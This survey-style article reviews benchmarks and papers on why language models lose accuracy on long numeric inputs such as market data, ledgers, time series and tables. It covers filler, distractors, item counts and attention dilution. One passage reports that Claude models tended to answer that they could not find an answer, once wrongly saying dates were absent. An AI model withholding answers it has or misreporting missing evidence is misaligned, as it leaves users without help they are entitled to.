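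Yen and colleagues found that prediction scores sometimes rose at moderate lengths before falling. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 0.68 at 8,000 tokens to 1.00 at 32,000 and 64,000, then fell to 0.93 at 128,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score dipped, peaked at 1.60 at 64,000 tokens, then fell to 1.17. Across all models, the decline from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens was more statistically significant for prediction than for retrieval.

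The changes in any single commercial model's prediction scores could easily be luck, though, because Yen and colleagues used only 50 questions per data set for these models to limit the cost. With five equally likely answers, random guessing on 50 questions would score between about 9% and 31% in 95% of tests. Noise from the two market tasks alone could therefore shift a model's average z-score by a few tenths, which is about the size of most of the changes in the prediction columns. The falls in tracking are several times larger and much harder to attribute to chance.

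The market tasks also left little accuracy to lose. Over all 30 models and all lengths up to 128,000 tokens, the average was 22.9% on the competition data and 23.0% on the social media posts, against 20% for guessing. The scores for event forecasts were no more impressive. Yen and colleagues scored each forecast as

1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.75 by this rule, and the average over all models and lengths was 0.71. The result doesn't mean that longer histories make good market forecasters bad. Most of these models had found little to predict with at any length, which is also true of many people who study markets.

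GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used only two past examples from a long history of market data in its reasoning. In both, the answer matched the last number in the list, so the model treated this as the rule and got the new case wrong.

### Finding a risk without acting on it

Most of these tests have a correct answer. An investment judgment often doesn't, but a researcher can still measure how much a particular fact changes it. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, did this with risk disclosures, the passages in company reports that warn investors about possible trouble. For each of twelve US companies they wrote one such paragraph, for instance about a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They put it into a shortened company report and asked a model whether to buy or sell. Then they replaced the paragraph with each of five neutral ones of equal length:

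influence = judgment with the disclosure − average judgment with neutral text

Liu and Liu lengthened the input from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens by adding accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company. The relevant facts stayed the same, so a sensible analyst would have had no reason to weigh the risk differently.

Their main model was a 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. At 2,000 tokens, the disclosure made it 3.2 percentage points more likely to recommend selling. The effect was 0.5 points at 8,000 tokens, 0.1 at 32,000 and 0.4 at 128,000. At the two longest lengths, the disclosure shifted the model's answer no more than an irrelevant paragraph did. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly about the risk, it gave the facts correctly for all twelve companies at every length.

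Longer inputs weakened the model's response to the severity of a risk more than its ability to rank risks by severity. Liu and Liu wrote seven versions of each disclosure, ranging from a nearly harmless problem to near bankruptcy. At 2,000 tokens, the probability of a sell recommendation was 23 percentage points higher for the worst version than for the mildest. At 128,000 tokens, the gap was only 4 points. But the model still ordered pairs of risks correctly 79% of the time, down from 93%.

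The disclosure affected stronger models' answers at longer input lengths than it did weaker models'. It shifted the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5's recommendation by 10.5 points at 2,000 tokens and by 3.4 at 128,000. A commercial model, qwen3.8-max, estimated the company's probability of default instead of giving a recommendation. The disclosure raised its estimate by 6.1 points at the shortest length and 3.2 at the longest, but with only twelve companies, this decline could be due to chance. The response of Google's low-cost Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shrank to about 18% of its original size, and the model also began to miss the facts, retrieving them for only seven of twelve companies.

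Real disclosures gave a similar but weaker result. Liu and Liu removed a passage written by the company from each of twenty annual reports. In excerpts of about 2,000 tokens, the passage shifted the 27-billion-parameter model's judgment by 3.7 points on average, although the margin of error just included zero. In the complete reports, the passage had no effect, even though the model retrieved it correctly in all twenty. Part of this contrast may be reasonable, because a full report contains other information that could make one risk matter less. The experiment with unrelated filler rules out that explanation.

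Liu and Liu also tested separately the effects of the input's total length and the distance between the disclosure and the question. With the input fixed at 8,000 tokens, moving the disclosure from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question did not measurably change its influence on the 9-billion-parameter model. Keeping it 1,000 tokens away and increasing the total from 8,000 to 32,000 lowered its influence by 0.8 points. This is a small effect in a small model, but it suggests that the amount of surrounding text reduced the disclosure's influence more than the distance did.

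Liu and Liu restored the disclosure's influence by having the model first answer a direct question about the risk, then placing that answer just before the request for a decision. At 128,000 tokens, the influence rose to 8.5 points, more than it had been at 2,000 tokens without this step. Copying the original paragraph to the same spot produced an influence of only 1.3 points, which is within noise. The model would therefore have scored perfectly on a retrieval test even though its recommendations did not reflect the facts it had retrieved.

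Financial conversations pose a related problem because figures change as people revise their plans. Cheung, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *TrackMem*, generated fifteen long conversations between investors. A price target might appear first as a suggestion, then as a decision and later as a revised decision. Their questions included 64 about the current value of a figure that had changed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 82.0% of these correctly from the full transcript and 88.3% when it received only the relevant passages. Its typical mistake was to give an outdated figure.

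Those transcripts are only about 10,000 tokens long, and Cheung and colleagues did not vary their length. The six-point gap is also not much larger than the sampling error on 64 questions. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning did slightly better with the full transcript (82.8%) than with the selected passages (80.5%). The conversations show how financial text can contain several plausible answers, only one of which is still valid, and longer records will usually contain more such answers.

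### Weather and other time series

NumericBench is the only test that directly compares accuracy on weather records of different lengths, using 200 and 400 records. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) generated questions from real weather, finance and healthcare data and found that models had limited success, but this is evidence of how hard the material is, not of how length affects accuracy. For now, most conclusions about long weather files rest on NumericBench and on studies of other series of measurements.

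One of those studies, *BEDTime* (Sen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025), lengthened series such as share prices and newborn babies' heart rates without adding information. It inserted extra points along straight lines between the existing ones, so the shape of the curve stayed the same. The model had to decide whether a description such as "rises, then levels off" fitted the series, or pick the right description out of four.

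Language models that read the time series as text became less accurate as the series grew longer. GPT and Gemini models declined gradually and smaller open models more sharply. However, Llama 3.1 8B, which Sen and colleagues single out for its sharp drops, was already close to chance on most of the original series. ChatTS and ChatTime, two models built for time series, take in the numbers directly instead of as text. Both improved with the extra points, so the added length was not harmful in itself.

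The extra points also had more decimal places, which take up more tokens. To check whether this mattered, Sen and colleagues multiplied the new values by 100 and converted them to whole numbers. Accuracy improved for every model except Qwen2.5-14B. Number formatting therefore accounts for some of the loss, which is a reason to round the readings in a long file before giving it to a model.

Length was a poor guide to difficulty across data sets. GPT-5.4-mini recognized correct descriptions 89% of the time for artificial series of 2,048 points, which had clear patterns, but only 68% of the time for noisy series of just 12 real share prices. Its score on the artificial series rose to 97% when it received them as graphs instead of lists of numbers.

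Two other benchmarks found little or no relationship between length and accuracy. In *MMTS-BENCH* (2026), the correlation between the two was below 0.08 in size, which means that length accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores. *TSQueryBench* (2026) measured how well models judge explanations of a time series, for series of 100 to 500 points:

| Model | 100 points | 200 | 300 | 500 |
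|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 72% | 74% | 74% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% | 68% | 69% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 56% | 54% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 47% | 66% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 25% | 24% | 32% |

Gemma 4 31B lost nine points and Gemma 3 12B gained nineteen, while the other four hardly changed. These series are short compared with the inputs in the financial tests. NumericBench's lists of 1,000 numbers average 6,600 tokens, so 500 values would be about 3,300. A flat result over that range is consistent with a steep fall at 128,000 tokens, but it means a few hundred extra readings don't necessarily lower accuracy.

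The correlation in *MMTS-BENCH* also comes from different questions, so if the longer series happened to have easier questions, that could hide a loss of accuracy from length. Sen and colleagues keep the curve and the question the same as the input gets longer, so the decline they found is stronger evidence for models that read numbers as text.

### Large tables

Most numeric data that people give to a model comes in tables, and most results show that accuracy falls as tables get longer. *RUST-BENCH* (2025) grouped tables by size, from 10,000 to 85,000 tokens. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all became steadily less accurate as the tables grew. The decline steepened somewhere between 35,000 and 50,000 tokens, which is about the length of NumericBench's long stock and weather files.

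*Same Content, Different Representations* (2025) compared language models with other systems for answering questions about tables. All of them did worse on long tables, and the models that read the table directly were the most sensitive to length. Weaver, a hybrid that combines a language model with database queries, fell from 57.2% to 35.4% on tables that were only partly structured. Every kind of system had trouble with tables of more than 20 columns, which fits NumericBench's finding that irrelevant attributes in a record can lower accuracy. Systems that write code to process the table lose less accuracy. In *TableReasoner* (2025), their accuracy stayed fairly stable, while the accuracy of models that read the table directly fell sharply.

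Larger tables aren't always harder, however. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) pooled tables from three collections and found that accuracy did not fall steadily as table size increased. Scores were low for the smallest tables because many of them came from a collection with harder questions, such as calculating percentage growth from two rows with unclear headings. *RUST-BENCH* also compares different tables at different sizes, and it gives more complicated reasoning as one reason accuracy fell on the larger ones.

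The table studies also rely on older models. Even *LEAPS*, the most recent of the long financial tests, does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. But its results show that models released at least two years after those of 2024 still lose accuracy on longer inputs, and that a model that retrieves well at 512,000 tokens may not be able to track an order book accurately at that length.

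## Is length itself to blame, or the extra work and clutter?

A file with ten years of share prices differs from a file with one month of prices in four ways that could each cause errors. Questions about the whole file need more items, because an average covers about 2,500 prices instead of 20. The file contains more distractors, the evidence can be further from the question, and there are more tokens. Most long inputs, including NumericBench's enlarged files, increase all four together, so we can't tell from a lower score which one caused it.

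Researchers have tried to separate the four factors by changing one and holding the others fixed. In their experiments, accuracy usually falls most with extra items and with distractors that resemble the evidence. Plain filler can also lower accuracy a lot, but mainly in small or older models.

### Padding a problem without changing it

In *Same Task, More Tokens*, an early padding study, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) wrote true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. For example, if Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, is Samantha younger than Julian? They put each fact in a short paragraph and padded the input from 250 tokens to 3,000. Average accuracy across five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing gives 50%, so the models lost more than half their advantage over chance.

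In one version, the only padding was more copies of the two relevant paragraphs. This removed the distractors and always kept a copy of each fact close to the question. Accuracy still fell for all five models, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less than they did with irrelevant padding. This is early evidence that extra tokens can reduce accuracy by themselves, but 3,000 tokens is a short input for today's models.

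Du and colleagues placed up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the evidence and the question. They used four tasks: adding up three of 50 variables listed in the evidence, school mathematics, a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, and writing short programs. The mathematics should have been especially easy, because the evidence included the steps of a worked solution. Most of the experiments used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

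Du and colleagues tested whether the models could still retrieve the evidence by asking them to copy it and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama copied 97% of the exam problems without error, the same as with no filler. Yet its accuracy on the exam fell from 63% to 39%.

The phrase "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title is accurate for that result but not for all of them. At 30,000 tokens, Llama's recitation score on the variable task had fallen from 100% to 83%, and Mistral's on the exam had fallen from 97% to 69%. The models also recited and solved the problems in separate runs, so a model that finds and copies the evidence perfectly when told to may still fail to use it when solving the problem.

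In one printed example of this, the problem defines x1 as 100, x2 as x1, and x3 as x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly restated that x2 equals 100, but then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't find x3.

### Removing the distractors, then the distance

The essays could have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. They then moved the spaces in front of the evidence, which put the evidence next to the question. Finally, they put filler back between the two but masked it so that the model gave it no attention. The masked tokens still counted as positions, so the question was as far from the evidence as before.

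The work stays the same in all these versions. The table shows what else grows with the amount of filler.

| Filler | Meaningful distractors | Distance from evidence to question | Tokens the model can attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays in between | More | Grows | More |
| Spaces in between | None | Grows | More |
| Spaces before the evidence | None | Same | More |
| Masked tokens in between | None | Grows | Same |
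| Masked tokens before the evidence (not tested) | None | Same | Same |

The next table shows the accuracy without filler, in percent, and how many percentage points each model lost with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Model and task | No filler | Essays between | Spaces between | Spaces before | Masked between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | 96 | −85 | −48 | −20 | −50 |
| Llama, mathematics | 88 | −12 | −7 | −7 | −20 |
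| Llama, exam | 63 | −24 | −20 | −19 | −21 |
| Llama, programs | 57 | −48 | −32 | −18 | −50 |
| Mistral, variable sums | 68 | −66 | −28 | −17 | −34 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 71 | −34 | −30 | −8 | −15 |
| Mistral, exam | 54 | −20 | −14 | −10 | −12 |
| Mistral, programs | 35 | −35 | −11 | −10 | −8 |

Essays lower accuracy more than spaces do in every row, and the difference is the effect of distraction. Moving the spaces in front of the evidence removes the distance without changing the number of spaces. The move reduced Llama's loss on variable sums from 48 points to 20, so distance seems to explain more than half of that loss. On the exam, it reduced Llama's loss by only one point, so the effect of distance depends heavily on the task.

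Each control removes only one of the two problems. When the evidence is adjacent, the remaining losses of up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral can't come from distance, but the model still has 30,000 spaces to attend to. Masking removes that burden but leaves the distance, and Llama's score on variable sums then fell 50 points from 97%.

Accuracy clearly declines overall, but the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Mistral's score on the mathematics problems without filler was 70.6% in one experiment and 64.2% in another, so gaps of a few points between columns mean little. Llama's loss on variable sums with masked filler also fluctuated, from 35 points at 7,500 tokens to 24 at 15,000, 70 at 26,250 and 50 at 30,000.

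The missing control is masked filler placed before the evidence. The model would attend to the same tokens as in the short problem, at the same distances from one another, and only their position numbers would be higher. Llama and Mistral use rotary encoding, in which the score for a query and a key depends on the difference between their positions. If the query is at position m, the key is at position n, and the filler moves both by k, then

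(m + k) − (n + k) = m − n

so the score is exactly what it was in the short problem. An encoding of relative distance therefore predicts no loss, however much masked filler the tester adds. If accuracy did fall, the likely culprits would be rounding errors or a mistake in the masking.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports a test close to this control. Shifting all the position numbers changed only 40 of 948,000 answers from 21 models with relative encodings when the calculations used 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, which are less precise but save memory, accuracy moved by up to about two points for all but one of the rotary models. *When Precision Meets Position* (2024) traced most of this kind of rounding error to the first token of the input.

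In models of this kind, a higher token count has almost no effect unless it also gives the model more to attend to or puts the evidence further away. "Length alone" in the title by Du and colleagues covers both effects. The difference between them hardly matters to a user, because longer real text always adds tokens to attend to, but it matters to someone trying to fix the model, since the two problems may need different solutions.

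### How neutral is blank filler?

Models rarely or never see thousands of spaces or masked tokens in training, so these kinds of filler may not be fair stand-ins for ordinary irrelevant text. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested this. Masked filler again lowered exam scores, by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, in two models that Du's group had not used.

The result was very different in a simple retrieval task. Liu placed a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among random numbers, random words or copies of one neutral sentence, then asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens of this filler, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time. When Liu masked the same filler, hiding it from the model, accuracy dropped to about 50%, presumably because masking leaves a gap unlike anything in the model's training data. The 50-point loss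 in Du's masked experiment may therefore be larger than the loss the same distance would cause in normal text.

For at least one model, spaces are also a much more harmful filler than neutral text. On the exam, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler and 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, but only 36.0% with the same amount of spaces. A model has to process every token, including blank space that a human reader would skip. Du and colleagues chose spaces as the least distracting filler available, though, and in their tests spaces did less harm than essays.

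Stronger models tolerate spaces much better. Du and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 with spaces between the evidence and the question. At 30,000 tokens, both still got every variable sum right. GPT-4o lost 7 points in mathematics, 1 on the exam and 3 on the programs (only five of the 164). Gemini gained 6 points in mathematics and lost 4 on the exam and 2 on the programs. Its programming score had been down 11 points at 7,500 tokens but recovered as the input got longer.

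The paper also gives results for a Claude model, but they should not count as evidence. The model's rows for variable sums and programs are identical, including the decimals. All the other scores on variable sums without filler are whole percentages, so someone probably copied the variable-sums row from the programming task by mistake. The paper is inconsistent about the model's name too, calling it Claude 3.5 in one place and Claude 3.7 in another.

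Later results are consistent with those for GPT-4o and Gemini. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, a 2026 paper on five newer models, adding 8,000 tokens of spaces changed scores on school mathematics by between −4 and +2 points. The paper used only 50 questions per model, so those changes are well within noise.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reports a pilot experiment that extended the filler to 63,000 tokens, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The model received 100 arithmetic word problems, each twice at every length. As in the arrangement with adjacent evidence, the filler came before the problem, but it was ordinary prose without digits instead of spaces. Each prompt began with an instruction to end the response with a line giving the answer in a fixed format.

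| Input length in tokens | Wrong number | Answer line missing | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% | 29.5% |

The model's arithmetic didn't get worse as the input grew, but it left out the answer line more often. In 47 of the 51 cases where it did so at the longest length, it had still found the right number. The problem was always next to the question, while the instruction was up to 63,000 tokens away. Distance could explain this, but following a format and doing arithmetic are different skills, which could also explain it. Repeating the instruction beside the question could have separated the two explanations.

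Anchan and Sen fitted two connected straight lines to the combined failures and found a bend near 27,000 tokens. But they tested only five lengths, the failure rate was the same at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, and their search didn't allow a bend beyond 32,000, so the steep rise could have begun almost anywhere between 32,000 and 63,000 tokens. The bend also reflects missing answer lines, so it isn't evidence that the model's reasoning breaks down at a particular length.

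These arithmetic problems were easy for the model, and filler may do more harm when a problem is hard. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that on 30 math olympiad problems, a long irrelevant input lowered accuracy mainly on the medium and hard ones. Models also wrote less reasoning when the input contained unrelated text. A few hundred extra tokens shortened the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18%, and longer additions shortened it by half. Thinking less could reduce accuracy much more on hard problems than on easy ones.

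### Distractors that resemble the evidence

Irrelevant text lowers accuracy more when it looks like a possible answer. Liu replaced the neutral filler with more sentences about secret codes and kept the length and the position of the evidence the same. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% on inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

However, most of this loss came from inputs that gave a second code for the same word. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7305, even a perfect reader could only guess. The guess would be right half the time with one rival code and a quarter of the time with three. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was between 25% and 52% for the five models when there was at least one rival code, and at least 97% when there was none. Codes for other words barely reduced accuracy at those lengths. The experiment is good evidence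 that contradictions reduce accuracy, but it exaggerates how easily similar text causes errors.

A fairer test uses distractors that a careful reader can rule out. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) ran such a test on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells software that picks out relevant passages to give to a model, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

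In one test, the model had to find the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The correct sentence said to write every week. The distractors gave advice from a professor, the classmate's worst advice, advice from a high-school classmate, and advice the narrator no longer believed in. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss in accuracy grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to respond that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

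Accuracy also fell as the input grew when there were no distractors, and it fell faster when the question and the relevant sentence were less similar in wording and meaning. The models handled the same pairs well in short inputs, so the pairs weren't too hard on their own. Chroma placed the relevant sentence at 11 different points in the input and found no notable difference in accuracy, which is evidence against distance as the main cause in this task. All 18 models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order than when the text made sense, and Chroma has no explanation for this.

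Chroma also compared full chat histories of about 113,000 tokens with extracts of about 300 tokens that contained only what the question required. All the models did much better with the extracts. Full histories are longer, contain distractors and require the model to search for the evidence, so the gap reflects the combined effect of all three. For Claude models, part of the gap comes from caution about answering. For example, when asked how many days had passed between two events, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates weren't in the history, even though they were.

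In Chroma's last test, models had to copy a sequence of up to 10,000 words, all identical except one. The work grows with the input, although Chroma describes its tests as isolating length. But the score is the share of the text copied correctly, so a model that made one mistake per thousand words would score about the same at any length. Scores fell steadily across all models, which means that their error rates rose. However, one early mistake can cause errors in everything after it, and several models kept repeating the common word until they reached their output limit.

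*MUDDLE* (2026) offers the cleanest comparison of distractor types because it holds total length fixed. GPT-5-mini answered questions about a document presented with others that were either on the same topic or chosen at random. Documents on the same topic lowered accuracy more than random ones, which left it close to the score with no extra documents. The effect was small, so distractors may hurt a strong model reading whole documents less than the tests with planted sentences suggest.

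The danger is greater when the whole input has the same form as the part that matters, as in a long financial record. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b a ledger one transaction at a time and asked for the new balance after each. Every transaction added about 400 tokens. Some referred to an entry at most twelve transactions earlier, or about 5,000 tokens, so the work per step and the distance to the evidence stayed roughly the same as the ledger grew.

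The model's error rate rose from 2% of steps on inputs below 2,000 tokens to 68% on inputs of 36,000 to 45,000. These figures leave out percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong. Some errors occurred because the model reached its 512-token output limit, but the rate was still 60% without them. The same model had done arithmetic just as well when 63,000 tokens of unrelated prose came first. The two experiments ran on different systems, so their exact rates aren't comparable, but that can't explain such a large contrast.

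The growing ledger contained more entries of the same form, but also the model's earlier answers, some of which were wrong. Its own mistakes in the input may make a model more likely to make others. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of similar entries.

### More items at the same length

Adding items usually adds tokens, so testers need a way to vary one without the other. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) examined the effects of both on sixteen models across eight tasks, such as counting the even numbers in a list or the positive reviews in a collection. It used only items that every model had classified correctly when they were presented individually. Most tasks were manageable below 50 items. All the models got noticeably worse above 200 items, and at 2,000 all scored below 20%. Longer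 inputs were associated with more errors, but the number of items had the stronger effect.

Small, steady error rates that add up over many items would produce this slow decline and then collapse, without any new weakness at high item counts. But accumulated errors don't fully explain the results, because the models also produced more answers that the testers couldn't read. In a version that required a label for each item, nearly 30% of answers were unreadable at 2,000 items.

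*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 reasoning models on puzzles, separately varying the difficulty, the number of statements, and the share of statements that matter. Each puzzle describes a group of people and then changes their attributes in order. One statement might be that everyone wearing green socks now listens to electronic music. The puzzle ends with a question about one person, such as what color Brent's socks are.

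The number of statements, which ranged from 20 to 250, affected accuracy more than any other setting. Going from 20 to 250 statements lowered GPT-5's accuracy, averaged over the other settings, from 100% to 76% and o3's from 99% to 68%. They were the only two models above 50% at 250 statements. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason scored 89% with 20 statements, 66% with 50 and 48% with 100.

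Kaiser and colleagues call the number of statements "task length", but it reflects the amount of work at least as much as the length of the input, because the model has to check whether each statement applies to Brent. If the Llama model had made errors at a steady rate per statement, its score would have fallen from 89% to about 75% with 50 statements and 56% with 100. The extra steps alone could therefore explain most of its loss, but probably not all of it.

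The token limit explains another part of the drop in accuracy. Input and output together couldn't exceed 32,000 tokens, and at 250 statements Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of room in 268 of 350 puzzles, compared with 32 for GPT-5. Gemini scored low on the longest puzzles mainly because it wrote too much, and a higher limit might have changed its score considerably.

More distractors didn't always make the puzzles harder. Most models did worst when between a quarter and half of the statements were about the person being asked about, and better when nearly all or very few were. When few statements are relevant, there is more to ignore, but that person's attributes also change less often. These opposing effects could explain why the middle range was hardest.

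*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) kept the input at about 128,000 tokens and made the task harder in other ways. The basic task was to find the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order in a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters. The table shows the success rates of two models at their high reasoning settings, with at most 16,000 output tokens.

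| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the five words in order | 97% | 62% |
| Find the longest run in order | 23% | 12% |
| Find the five words, with eight near misses scattered through the list | 1% | 0% |
| Find the five words, with the near misses grouped around them | 98% | 70% |

Scores here span nearly the whole possible range, even though the input length stays the same. Finding the longest run is harder because the model must check the whole list to rule out every other run, even if it has already read the right one, whereas in the basic task it can stop at the first success.

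The collapse with near misses is harder to explain. Each near miss was a run of five words with one pair in the middle swapped. In a random list of 26,000 words, more than 400 such runs should occur by chance, so it's unclear why eight more would reduce Claude's score from 97% to 1%. Perhaps something made the planted words stand out in the basic version. In word lists taken from real documents, scattered near misses lowered Claude's score only from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4's at 36%. Grouping the near misses raised both models' scores well above their scores on the basic task, probably because the group marked the place to look.

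Jain and Velingker also used shorter words to fit a list of 60,000 words, rather than 26,000, into the same number of tokens. GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%, even though it could use up to 128,000 output tokens. If its error rate per word had stayed constant, it would have scored about 82% on the longer list. Since the token count didn't change, something about searching through more words must have caused the drop. Models in these tests most often failed by running out of output tokens, which suggests that they had too much checking to do.

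The location of the evidence can matter as much as its amount. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) compared questions on inputs of equal length. Accuracy was lower when the answer needed more of the text, when the relevant parts were further apart, or when it took more steps of reasoning. As the inputs grew, accuracy dropped sharply on questions with scattered evidence but stayed fairly stable when the evidence was in one place.

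A correlation between input length and failure can be misleading. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that edit software over many steps, on restoring missing features of web applications. As the number of repairs that depended on one another rose from one to eight, the typical input grew from 47,500 tokens to 107,500 and the success rate fell from 83% to 23%. But most of the growth in input came as the number of repairs rose from one to four, and success kept falling after that. Among attempts at the same task, those with longer inputs were slightly more likely to succeed.

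## Are missed long-range dependencies the cause?

Li and colleagues attributed lower scores on long inputs to long-range dependencies but didn't specify what goes wrong inside the model. Other researchers have proposed specific faults. Irrelevant tokens may take attention away from the relevant one, the position encoding may represent long distances poorly, or information may fade before it reaches the answer.

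There is good evidence that models handle unfamiliar distances badly, which supports Li and colleagues. There is also good evidence that extra tokens draw attention away from the relevant one. This can happen even when the relevant token is right beside the question, so distance isn't the cause of this effect.

### How extra tokens dilute attention

Softmax weights add up to one, so every token added to an input takes some weight from the others. Suppose an input has n tokens and only one is relevant. Its score is higher than the others by d, and the others all have the same score. Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the weights unchanged, so we can set the other scores to 0 and the relevant one to d. Since e⁰ is 1, the relevant token's weight is

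weight = e^d ÷ (e^d + n − 1)

Solving for d gives the lead that the token needs to hold a given weight w:

d = log(n − 1) + log(w ÷ (1 − w))

where log is the natural logarithm. The second term is constant for a given weight, so the required lead grows with log n, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length.

| Tokens in the input | Weight with a lead of 8 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.75 |
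|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 14.9 |

Real scores are never all equal, but *Sessa* (2026) proves a version of the result that doesn't assume they are. The top token keeps a weight of at least 1 − δ whenever its score exceeds the next-highest score by at least log((n − 1) ÷ δ).

These formulas don't include distance, so a relevant token right before the question would lose as much weight as one at the start of the input. Dilution could help explain why Du and colleagues still found losses of up to 20 points when the evidence was next to the question.

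Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that dilution is unavoidable on long enough inputs. They showed that scores in a Transformer with a finite vocabulary stay within fixed limits however long the input is, and that every weight must then shrink in proportion to 1/n.

The proof doesn't give the input length at which dilution starts to do harm. That length depends on the spread between the highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread in two of Google's Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens of code, for every attention head (one of the copies of attention that run in parallel in each layer). The average was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. With a spread of 5.8, no token among 4,000 can have a weight above about 8%, so an average head can't focus on one token in an input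 that long. But the widest spread in the smaller model was 14.8. That would allow a weight of 96% even among 100,000 tokens, so the sharpest heads might still focus on one token in a long input.

Attention that is sharp on short inputs may not stay sharp on longer ones. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused on the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as they repeatedly doubled the set size. They saw the same tendency in Gemma when they asked it for the maximum of increasingly long lists, a task close to a NumericBench question.

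### Sharpening attention on longer inputs

One remedy is to multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with log n. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on models for tables, describes a version called Scalable Softmax, in which the factor is s × log n and the model learns a separate s for each head. If the relevant token's original lead is Δ, its weight becomes roughly

1 ÷ (1 + n^(1 − sΔ))

which no longer shrinks with length as long as sΔ is at least 1.

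An early test suggests that models need log n scaling mainly on inputs longer than those they trained on. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), the scaling significantly improved translation when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and was tested on longer ones. It made no significant difference when the training and test sentences covered the same range of lengths. A model can apparently learn a large enough lead for the lengths it trains on, so dilution may be a smaller problem for models trained extensively on long inputs.

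The right amount of sharpening is less settled. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proved that log n is the critical rate in a simplified model. With less sharpening, all tokens end up with nearly the same representation, and with more, each token stops receiving information from the others. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) showed that the right rate depends on how many tokens have attention scores close to the highest, and can range from the square root of log n to the square of log n. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that no single rate suits every attention head.

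If Hayase and Karakida are right, numeric files should be especially prone to dilution. A file of 300 stock records in the same format probably contains many more near matches than a novel with one odd sentence. This fits Sun and colleagues' explanation of NumericBench errors, which is that attention spreads over too many similar tokens.

### Ten thousand documents at the same distance

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested dilution directly. They trained a 600-million-parameter model to read a collection of documents and a question, then give the code number of the document that answers the question. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000, or about a million tokens.

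The position numbers restarted at the beginning of each document, and the question was always at position 300. The position encoding therefore put the first and last documents at the same distance from the question, so long distances can't explain any fall in accuracy.

The table shows the percentage of questions for which each system chose the right document, using a set of questions called HotpotQA.

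| System | 500 documents | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97.0 | 64.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 |
| With log n scaling | 96.5 | 85.8 | 73.5 | 56.8 |
| With a shortlist of 256 documents | 98.2 | 91.8 | 86.5 | 78.5 |
| Conventional search | 99.0 | 92.2 | 87.5 | 79.5 |

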